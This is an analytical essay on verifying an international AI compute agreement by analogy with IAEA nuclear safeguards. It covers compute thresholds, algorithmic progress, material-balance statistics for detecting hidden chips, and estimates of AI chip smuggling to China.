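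The IAEA also relaxed the goals where it could not meet them. At plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, measurement errors in the early 1980s were around 1% of the material, which at a large plant could exceed a significant quantity. At a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium, inspectors therefore aimed to detect the loss of up to five significant quantities instead of one. The IAEA defended this by arguing that a state would still have to enrich the uranium or put it through a reactor, which would give inspectors further chances to notice. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the IAEA gave more weight to the quantity goal than to the timeliness goal when it assessed its own performance.

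Inspectors had an easier task at reactors, where they could count fuel assemblies. They aimed to detect a single missing assembly, which at an ordinary power reactor held at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. AI chips can be counted individually like fuel assemblies, unlike powder, so an inspector with a complete list of a site's chips could in principle aim to detect a single missing chip.

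The comparison between chips and nuclear material is weaker when a violator takes small amounts from many places. The IAEA considered whether a state might take less than a significant quantity from each of many plants. It thought this would be unattractive to the state, which would have to combine different types of material and involve many people. It added that guarding against it would require inspections that no government would accept. A state that took a few hundred identical chips from each of 50 data centres would probably find them easier to combine, so an AI agreement would need a limit for the whole country as well as one for each site.

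### Is 8 kilograms too much?

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, argued that the IAEA should reduce its significant quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US government lets its experts say publicly that 4 kg can be enough. Cochran and Paine thought many states could build a bomb with less. They also objected to adding an allowance for manufacturing losses, because a state could recover much of the lost material and divert material from several sources at once.

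In their example of a small fuel plant, about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the equipment each year, and the operator can measure it only to within 10%. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year, so it takes about five years to approach 8 kg. With a limit of 1 kg, the IAEA would have to ask the operator to shut the plant and clean it out within the first year.

In September 1994, Bruno Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, replied that repeated reviews, which took account of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, had not found enough reason to change the values. He added, correctly, that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. That chance may be very small. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a test with a 5% false-alarm probability and a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg would have about a 43% chance of detecting the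 loss of 4 kg. Its chance of detecting the loss of 1 kg would be about 10%, only twice the false-alarm rate.

The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but that its member states "set the benchmarks". He thought lower limits could easily double the $68 million the agency spent each year on inspections. An official at a subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels objected that the hidden aim of the proposal was to shut down the reprocessing of spent fuel.

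Other experts took positions in between. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted a limit of 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could make a bomb from the smaller amounts and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His argument about terrorists seems a weak defence of the IAEA's figure, because safeguards exist mainly to catch governments, which have more skill and money.

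The IAEA has not changed its significant quantities. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded. The critics seem to have the better technical argument, and the strongest reply to them is the cost of more inspections. States that put a chip threshold into an AI treaty should expect the same difficulty in lowering it once they have built an inspectorate and a budget around it.

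### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven. These numbers had even less technical support than the IAEA's goals. According to Daley, the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The Soviet government saw every extra visit by foreign inspectors as an opportunity for espionage.

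A number chosen for political reasons can still make a large difference to the chance of detection. Suppose that seismologists record 50 events a year that could be earthquakes or explosions, and that inspectors visit the sites of some of them at random. If one event is a secret test, three visits have a 6% chance of reaching it and seven have a 14% chance. If five are secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one is about 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but they might also reach the site of a test and find nothing conclusive.

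Daley thinks AI will make this kind of bargain harder. Inspectors with better analytical tools could detect more violations from the same data, but they could also learn more secrets from it. A state might respond by restricting access, which would leave more uncertainty. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then use that uncertainty to demand more inspections.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans all nuclear test explosions, including those underground. Its network of 337 facilities monitors the ground, sea and air for shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. The treaty lists the stations but sets no detection probability. Designers generally used a benchmark of 1 kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT and about a twentieth of the Nagasaki bomb's yield. In 1997 the US National Academies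 wrote that the network had to detect explosions at "yields and confidence levels consistent with national goals". Governments had to decide whether the detection capability that engineers calculated for a given set of stations was enough.

Before the network was complete, analysts projected that the chance of at least one of its 80 radionuclide stations detecting a 1-kiloton atmospheric explosion within five days would range from about 20% in some regions to 90% in others. The seismic stations have since done better than the benchmark. According to a later National Academies assessment, they can detect explosions well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world with 90% confidence, provided that nobody muffles the blast.

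According to the same assessment, a state that wanted no more than a 10% chance of detection would have to stay below 1 kiloton in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America, even if it muffled the explosion. This threshold is arguably more useful for assessing deterrence than the 90% threshold, which indicates which tests monitors are likely to catch, because a cautious government may already be deterred by a 30% chance of detection. Tests with yields between the two thresholds may therefore be deterred even though monitors can't promise to detect them.

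Politics also influenced where the stations went. The National Academies point out that an international network has to treat the whole world more or less equally, while American intelligence can concentrate on the countries that concern the US government. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* argues that the network will miss tests below a certain yield. The network's experts reply that they can detect any "militarily relevant" test. Both claims can be true, because the two sides disagree about whether very small tests matter.

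### Treaties that counted visits

The missile treaties set inspection quotas rather than a detection probability. Under the INF Treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. START allowed 28 inspections of its main types each year: 15 to check declared data, 10 to count warheads and 3 at sites that a party had declared closed. New START allowed 18 a year, with 10 at bases with deployed weapons and 8 at other sites.

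Critics of New START pointed to the drop in the annual inspection quota, from 28 under START to 18. Supporters replied that inspectors could now do two formerly separate jobs in one visit, and that they had fewer sites to inspect, about 35 in Russia compared with 70 across the former Soviet Union under START. That works out at 0.4 visits per site each year under START and 0.5 under New START, so the lower quota was not necessarily weaker.

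A quota implies a detection probability only once someone specifies the violation. If one of 20 bases has extra warheads all year, and inspectors visit ten different bases at random and would recognise the violation 80% of the time, the detection probability is 40%. If the extra warheads are there for only three months, and the visits are spread evenly over the year, the probability falls to about 10%. Negotiators avoided settling such assumptions by agreeing on a number of visits, which also made compliance easy to check. But two governments can sign the same quota with very different ideas of what it would detect.

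Researchers have tried to compare treaties in other ways. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University hosted about 60 arms control professionals, students and early-career researchers for two days to work with its treaty data. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for "verification intensity", using six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access have the most weight. Whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover have somewhat less, and the independence of inspectors and provisions for national intelligence have the least.

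START scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7, ahead of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored only 18.8. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and ability to demand strict checks from the other.

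The score describes a treaty's provisions, and a high score doesn't show that inspectors would catch a violation. The weights are also a matter of judgment, and users can change them in an online tool. START and New START score within two points of each other, although critics such as DeSutter considered New START much less verifiable. The six variables don't include the number of inspections per year, which was part of that dispute.

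*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a second study from the same event, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95% of cases under bilateral treaties, while an international institution did the inspecting in 47% of cases under multilateral ones. Institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These are only correlations, but they fit the history of numerical goals. Two rivals can bargain over a quota of visits, whereas an institution that must treat its members alike needs a common technical standard.

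Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new institution for a multilateral AI treaty, with continuous monitoring of data such as power use and chip exports. They argue that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. Under their proposal, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. An automatic trigger would need a numerical threshold, and the parties would have to agree in advance how many false alarms to accept. The IAEA has kept the same significant quantities for almost 50 years, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the parties would also have to revise their threshold often.

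## How much hidden computing power would matter

The IAEA based its significant quantity on the amount of plutonium in one bomb. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous AI system, so negotiators would have much less evidence for choosing a limit. They could set it as the total FLOP in one training run, the number of chips in one cluster, a share of the world's computing power, or a ratio to the largest lawful project.

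The number of chips needed to perform a given total of FLOP depends on how long the hidden project runs. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 80 of them a year. The table applies the same rate to larger runs. It assumes a world stock of 20 million H100e, because the research group Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that one million was about 5% of its estimate of the total.

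| Training run | FLOP | H100e needed to finish in a year | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.0004% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 240 | 0.001% |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Loosest ban listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| Largest run in December 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10²⁷ | 400,000 | 2% |

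The figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, comes from Epoch AI. The group also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Developers rarely publish the size of their newest training runs, so the last row extends that trend by 17 months.

### FLOP in one training run

A limit on what AI models can do would address the danger more directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff drafted the treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP ban, therefore prefers to limit FLOP. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts and that inspectors can check it from outside.

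The proposed ban starts at about 1/500 of the computing power used to train Grok 4, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. MIRI doesn't think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants a low limit because training methods would improve in the year or two before a treaty took effect, and because nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would need. It accepts that too low a limit would sacrifice a lot of useful AI, and the treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) kept the same thresholds.

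Scher and colleagues propose a stricter limit for existing models, banning further training above 10²³ FLOP. Developers have released many of these models openly, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.

A limit on single runs does not reflect how developers work, since they also need chips for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. A hidden project that divided its spending as OpenAI did would need about ten times as much compute as its final run, or 800 H100e for a year instead of 80.

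Inspectors probably shouldn't rely on that factor of ten. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the ratio is smaller in FLOP than in dollars, and a project that copies known methods can skip many experiments. It is safer to define a significant violation by the final run alone.

Even then, a limit on single runs leaves gaps. A hundred experiments of just under 10²² FLOP each add up to almost 10²⁴, although none of them would need approval under the draft treaty's training limits. A separate ban on some kinds of research is meant to cover this. A training limit also doesn't restrict the compute used to run a finished model. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone had already trained a dangerous model, states would have to control its use as well, which would require more intrusive checks.

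### Chips in one cluster

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e outside monitored sites follows partly from its FLOP thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their two-year figure is shorter than the five years given earlier because they assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic and 50% of peak speed.

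The limit also reflects who owns chips and which clusters inspectors can find. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16. Like the IAEA's deadlines, the limit is a compromise between what might be dangerous and what seemed practical.

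Many small clusters pose a problem for any such limit. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. MIRI later used a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to study networks of much smaller sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that MIRI added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster as a result, and estimates that this change would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites. The violator would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could report it.

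That argument depends on the size of the whole network, so the 16-chip limit works better as a trigger for registration than as the counterpart of a significant quantity. A thousand clusters of 16 H100e each would all stay within the limit while holding 16,000 H100e in total. Even at a quarter of the usual efficiency, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. To judge whether a rival's hidden chips were dangerous, a government would have to estimate the total across the rival's country.

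Baker and colleagues study verification at a larger scale, where thousands of chips are used over several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for three months could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. Their approach exempts smaller users, but they caution that someone still has to show that a rule at any given scale addresses the danger it is meant to prevent.

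### Shares and ratios

A limit of 0.1% of the world's stock would currently be 20,000 H100e, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in two years. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If it grew as much again the next year, the same 0.1% would permit 52,000 H100e, even though the limit ought to be tighter by then because better training methods would probably have made each chip more useful.

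Measuring a violation as a share of the world's stock can also understate how much it matters to one country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of a world stock of 20 million, but roughly a third of China's computing power.

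A ratio to the largest lawful project would handle growth better, because it compares the violator with the rival it is trying to catch. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A hidden project with 1% of the world's stock would have between a fifteenth and a tenth as much compute as OpenAI. These totals include experiments as well as final runs, which avoids the problem with FLOP limits. But they also include the chips that serve OpenAI's customers. A hidden project with no customers could use all its compute for research, so the ratio understates how close it is to OpenAI.

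### Why the significant amount shrinks

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, a project that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. A threshold set at *C* today will by then be too high by a factor of 2^(*t*/*h*).

The value of *h* is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% credible interval of twofold to fiftyfold. That makes *h* about 3.6 months, with a range of 2 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

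| Fall in compute needed per year | *h* in months | Threshold too high after two years by | H100e that then do the work of 10,000 today | Years after Grok 4 until a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 4 times | 2,500 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 | 9 times | 1,100 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 100 times | 100 | 2.7 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 | 2,500 times | 4 | 1.6 |

The last column makes MIRI's low threshold look less extreme. On Epoch AI's best guess, a training run at the proposed limit could match Grok 4 by early 2028. The limit on clusters would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, the figure Scher and colleagues use, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100e to about 0.2 within four years. That is the capacity of an ordinary home computer, since MIRI estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer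 hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

A violator who imitates existing models might benefit from even faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute later developers need to reproduce a given capability halves every two months. One reader of the LessWrong version objected that a few models drive the result, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers, the reader argued, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which later developers could easily improve on. The objection seems right about progress at the frontier of efficiency, but a hidden project trying to catch up could benefit from the same easy improvements.

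There is also evidence that small projects gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the advantage of modern transformer models over an older design grew with training compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress works like this, a project with few chips misses much of it. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the paper's estimates for the larger training runs that a treaty would cover are extrapolations. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which may help small projects too.

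Progress could even accelerate inside the hidden project if its AI systems took over the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly a hidden project's situation. In the model, progress speeds up indefinitely if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the research that the chips can do and the ceiling on research set by tasks that only humans can perform. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 doublings for the chips and 3.45 for the ceiling, and progress speeds up indefinitely in 49% of the simulations. The condition doesn't depend on how many chips the project has, although a smaller project would move more slowly. This is worrying for anyone hoping to find a safe number of hidden chips. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for training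 and experiments, which a small project would be the first to run short of.

Any agreement would need a way to lower its limits. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could block a lower limit that hurt its industry. A gradual decline in the compute needed would at least give them time to negotiate, but Scher and colleagues point out that some advances arrive all at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

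### Absolute amounts or ratios

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just from their share of the total. They are replying to people who say a treaty need only track new chips, because these will soon vastly outnumber the old ones. If 100,000 hidden chips are enough to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, those chips are dangerous even if lawful projects have ten million.

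The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more weight to the ratio. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments let lawful computing power grow while holding back algorithmic progress. The reason, according to the discussion under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, is that new algorithms spread to hidden projects but new chips don't. If lawful projects advance mainly by adding chips, a hidden project falls further behind.

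The same discussion quotes the group's estimate of how much compute China could divert if it started a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100e. The two sides would read this estimate very differently, because it is a small share of the world's compute, but 1.5 million H100e could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months.

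If the danger of a hidden project depends on its size relative to the largest lawful project, it grows when a treaty reduces lawful computing power. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100e. If the largest lawful project has two million, the hidden project has 5% as much computing power. If the treaty has cut the largest lawful project to 50,000, the same hidden project has twice as much. In a long pause, the state could also use that lead for years.

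Letting lawful projects grow is also dangerous. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips in Plan A "dry tinder" because companies or governments could quickly redirect them to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* treats this criticism as serious and suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits compute, which would also be easier to enforce.

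The disagreement depends largely on what a government fears. If it shares MIRI's worry about losing control of AI, it should care about the absolute amount of hidden computing power, since an uncontrollable system is dangerous whoever is ahead. The ratio should matter more to a government worried about the balance of power. A government with both fears could calculate a limit each way and use the smaller.

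Suppose it considers a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP dangerous with today's methods, and allows for a hidden project that lasts a year. The absolute limit is then 400,000 H100e. Suppose it also rejects any hidden project with more than 5% of the compute of the largest lawful one, which has 2.5 million H100e. The ratio then gives a limit of 125,000 H100e, which applies because it is stricter. If methods improve tenfold over the next year, the absolute limit falls to 40,000 and becomes the stricter one. But if a treaty has meanwhile cut the largest lawful project to 50,000 H100e, the ratio gives a limit of only 2,500.

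## Uncertainty in counts of a country's AI chips and the smallest detectable diversion

The limits calculated above ranged from 2,500 to 400,000 H100e. Whether an inspector would notice that many chips missing from a whole country depends largely on how accurately anyone can estimate the number the country should have. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium and approach it with a calculation called a material balance.

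### The material balance

The inspector starts with the stock at the beginning of a period, adds what the country produced and imported, and subtracts what it exported and scrapped. This gives the stock that ought to be there. The inspector then counts the chips and compares:

unexplained difference = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − closing count

If no chips are missing and every entry is correct, the difference is zero. In practice every entry contains some error, so even an honest country will show a difference, either positive or negative. The table gives an invented example.

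| Entry | H100e | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Production | + 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Imports | + 600,000 | 12,000 |
| Exports | − 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Retirements | − 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Closing count | − 2,460,000 | 5,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 40,000 | 28,000 |

The standard error in the last row, usually written σ, follows from the others. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so in thousands of H100e:

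σ = √(20² + 2² + 12² + 2² + 15² + 5²) ≈ 28

With errors of this size, an honest country would show a gap of at least 40,000 H100e about 8% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector's figures don't all come from the inspected state. Suppose the state leaves 100,000 H100e out of its first declaration, and the inspector copies the opening stock from that declaration. The missing chips never enter the calculation, so the books balance. To find them, the inspector needs outside evidence about the opening stock, such as manufacturers' sales records, which is usually much less precise than a count.

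### The smallest detectable diversion

Suppose the inspector accepts a false-alarm probability of 5%. The alarm threshold is then 1.645σ, because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time. If *M* chips are missing, the unexplained difference varies around *M* instead of zero, with the same spread. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, *M* has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold. In general:

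smallest detectable diversion = (*z* for false alarms + *z* for detection) × σ

With a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection probability, the smallest detectable diversion is (1.645 + 1.645) × σ, or 3.29σ. The invented country could divert about 93,000 H100e before the inspector had a 95% chance of noticing. With the IAEA's "high" detection probability of 90%, the multiplier is 2.93 and the figure is 83,000. Smaller diversions are still risky for the violator, since a diversion of about 47,000 would set off the alarm half the time.

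The smallest detectable diversion is much larger for the whole world. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100e, slightly more than the 20 million used above. If someone could establish that total with a standard error of 1%, σ would be 220,000 H100e and the smallest detectable diversion would be about 720,000 H100e. The largest training run of December 2026 would need only about 400,000 H100e for a year, if the trend in training compute has held.

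An error of 0.1% would reduce the smallest detectable diversion to 72,000 H100e. But detecting a diversion of 80 H100e, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, would require a standard error of about 24 H100e, or roughly one part in a million. No national or global balance is likely to be that precise. Enforcing a treaty with a threshold as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose would therefore require other evidence.

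### Why chips are easier to count than plutonium

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, so inspectors have to measure plutonium that is spread through tanks and pipes. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT analysed how well material balances worked at such plants and found that the smallest detectable diversion at a large plant was enough plutonium for many bombs.

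The error grows with the amount of material. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error (σ) of 1%, or 80 kg. The smallest detectable diversion is then 263 kg, or about 33 of the IAEA's significant quantities. An inspector could meet the 5% and 95% targets exactly and still have little chance of noticing the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

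Declared chips don't have this problem, because inspectors can count them individually by serial number. The first verified count becomes the opening stock of the next period, so the error in the original opening stock doesn't carry into later balances. If the state also registers every chip that arrives or leaves, the balance stays almost exact.

Estimates of the chips a state left out of its first declaration are much less precise than counts of chips at declared sites. The smallest detectable diversion could therefore be a few dozen chips for removals from declared sites and several hundred thousand for chips the state hid before the first count.

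Past production is one source of error in counting those older chips. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled chip dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls on them took effect. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and a company with dies and memory can assemble finished chips later. A record of the chips that existed on a given date would miss these dies and memory, so the opening stock has to include major components.

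Chip failures also make the count uncertain. If a country has two million chips and engineers estimate that 5% fail each year, give or take one percentage point, the expected number of failures is uncertain by 20,000 a year. A state could then report up to about 66,000 more failures than occurred before an inspector who checked only the total had a 95% chance of noticing. The agreement could largely remove this error by requiring owners to hand over broken chips, which inspectors could count like working ones.

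Resale is harder to deal with because a manufacturer knows whom it sold a chip to but often not where the chip is now. One commercial case resembles a material balance. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The unexplained difference is about 50,000 processors, or 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved in court that these went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Inspectors can conclude little from a gap of this size without knowing the errors in both numbers.

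### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

The best evidence of how far sales records differ from reality comes from chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. This smuggling doesn't violate a treaty, and China could still declare the chips if it joined one. But an inspector who relied on Nvidia's records would place them in the wrong country.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They extrapolated from cases reported by six news outlets. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers mentioned implied a total stock of around 100,000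 H100s, although Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

They also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. In October 2023, the same two analysts estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, but their later median for that year is 11 times as high.

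Official data are little better. The American agency that enforces the controls had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and Chinese law reportedly restricts its investigations inside China. Chip companies have little legal incentive to find out where their products end up.

Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two methods. The first estimates how many chips leave legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI compiled a database of alleged cases totaling nearly 300,000 H100e. About half of that total comes from one US indictment, which concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers but explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000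 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Suppose 130,000 H100e of the alleged diversion took place. If investigators found 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 160,000. If they found 25%, it is 520,000, and if they found 10%, it is 1.3 million. The 25% is an estimate rather than a measurement of chip smuggling, and Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

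The second method is based on sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The median was 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two methods, giving more weight to the first, to get the final median of 660,000.

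Averaging also made the final interval narrower than either original. That is justified if the two methods make independent errors, but both use some of the same news reports and may include the same chips. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than Epoch AI's interval.

For the same reason, agreement between research groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI took much of its second method from Grunewald and Fist. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from their 2024 figure and reached a total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's median is 23% higher than Zakaria's in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power (H100e), because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest models. An inspector could avoid this problem by keeping a separate balance for each model of chip.

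ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates of China's total compute also vary widely, and argues that the US government should monitor cloud companies to reduce this variation.

Documented cases give only a very low minimum. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and Chinese government records. It identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. At that price per chip, the shipments would contain around 440 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

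Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the same point to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, comparing smuggling to an iceberg. He said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is below the surface. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 200,000 if half are hidden and a million if 90% are.

The width of Epoch AI's 90% interval approximates the smallest detectable diversion. For a normally distributed estimate, a 90% interval extends 1.645σ in each direction, so its full width is 3.29σ, the same multiple as in the formula above. Epoch AI's interval is 1.3 million H100e wide. The distribution is skewed, so the conversion is rough, but an inspector with no better evidence than Epoch AI could overlook a diversion of around a million H100e, when China's total was only about two million. Inspectors would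 need much more accurate counts, which access to company records should give them.

### How much a government could divert before an agreement

Smugglers work for profit and mostly supply ordinary businesses. A government that planned to break an agreement could divert chips more systematically and start before the agreement took effect.

For its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and it places the deal in 2029.

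The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median of 1.5 million is about 0.75% of the stock. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that the United States discovers the project later. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100e.

A maximum of 1.4% is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had already moved 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's stock, to China by the end of 2025. The scenario's stock is nine times as large, so the same amount would be only 0.3% of it. Many smuggled chips are also presumably in ordinary data centres that China would have no particular reason to hide.

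Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators could trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the Plan A scenario, similarly puts about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that states could declare. His figure only partly supports the 98.5% estimate because it describes where chips are when nobody is trying to hide them.

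The group's interval is a share of the world's compute, and China had only about 9% of that in 2025, if smuggled chips were a third of its total. If China's share stayed the same, a diversion of 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 15% of China's own. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips, which would leave at most 1.5% unaudited.

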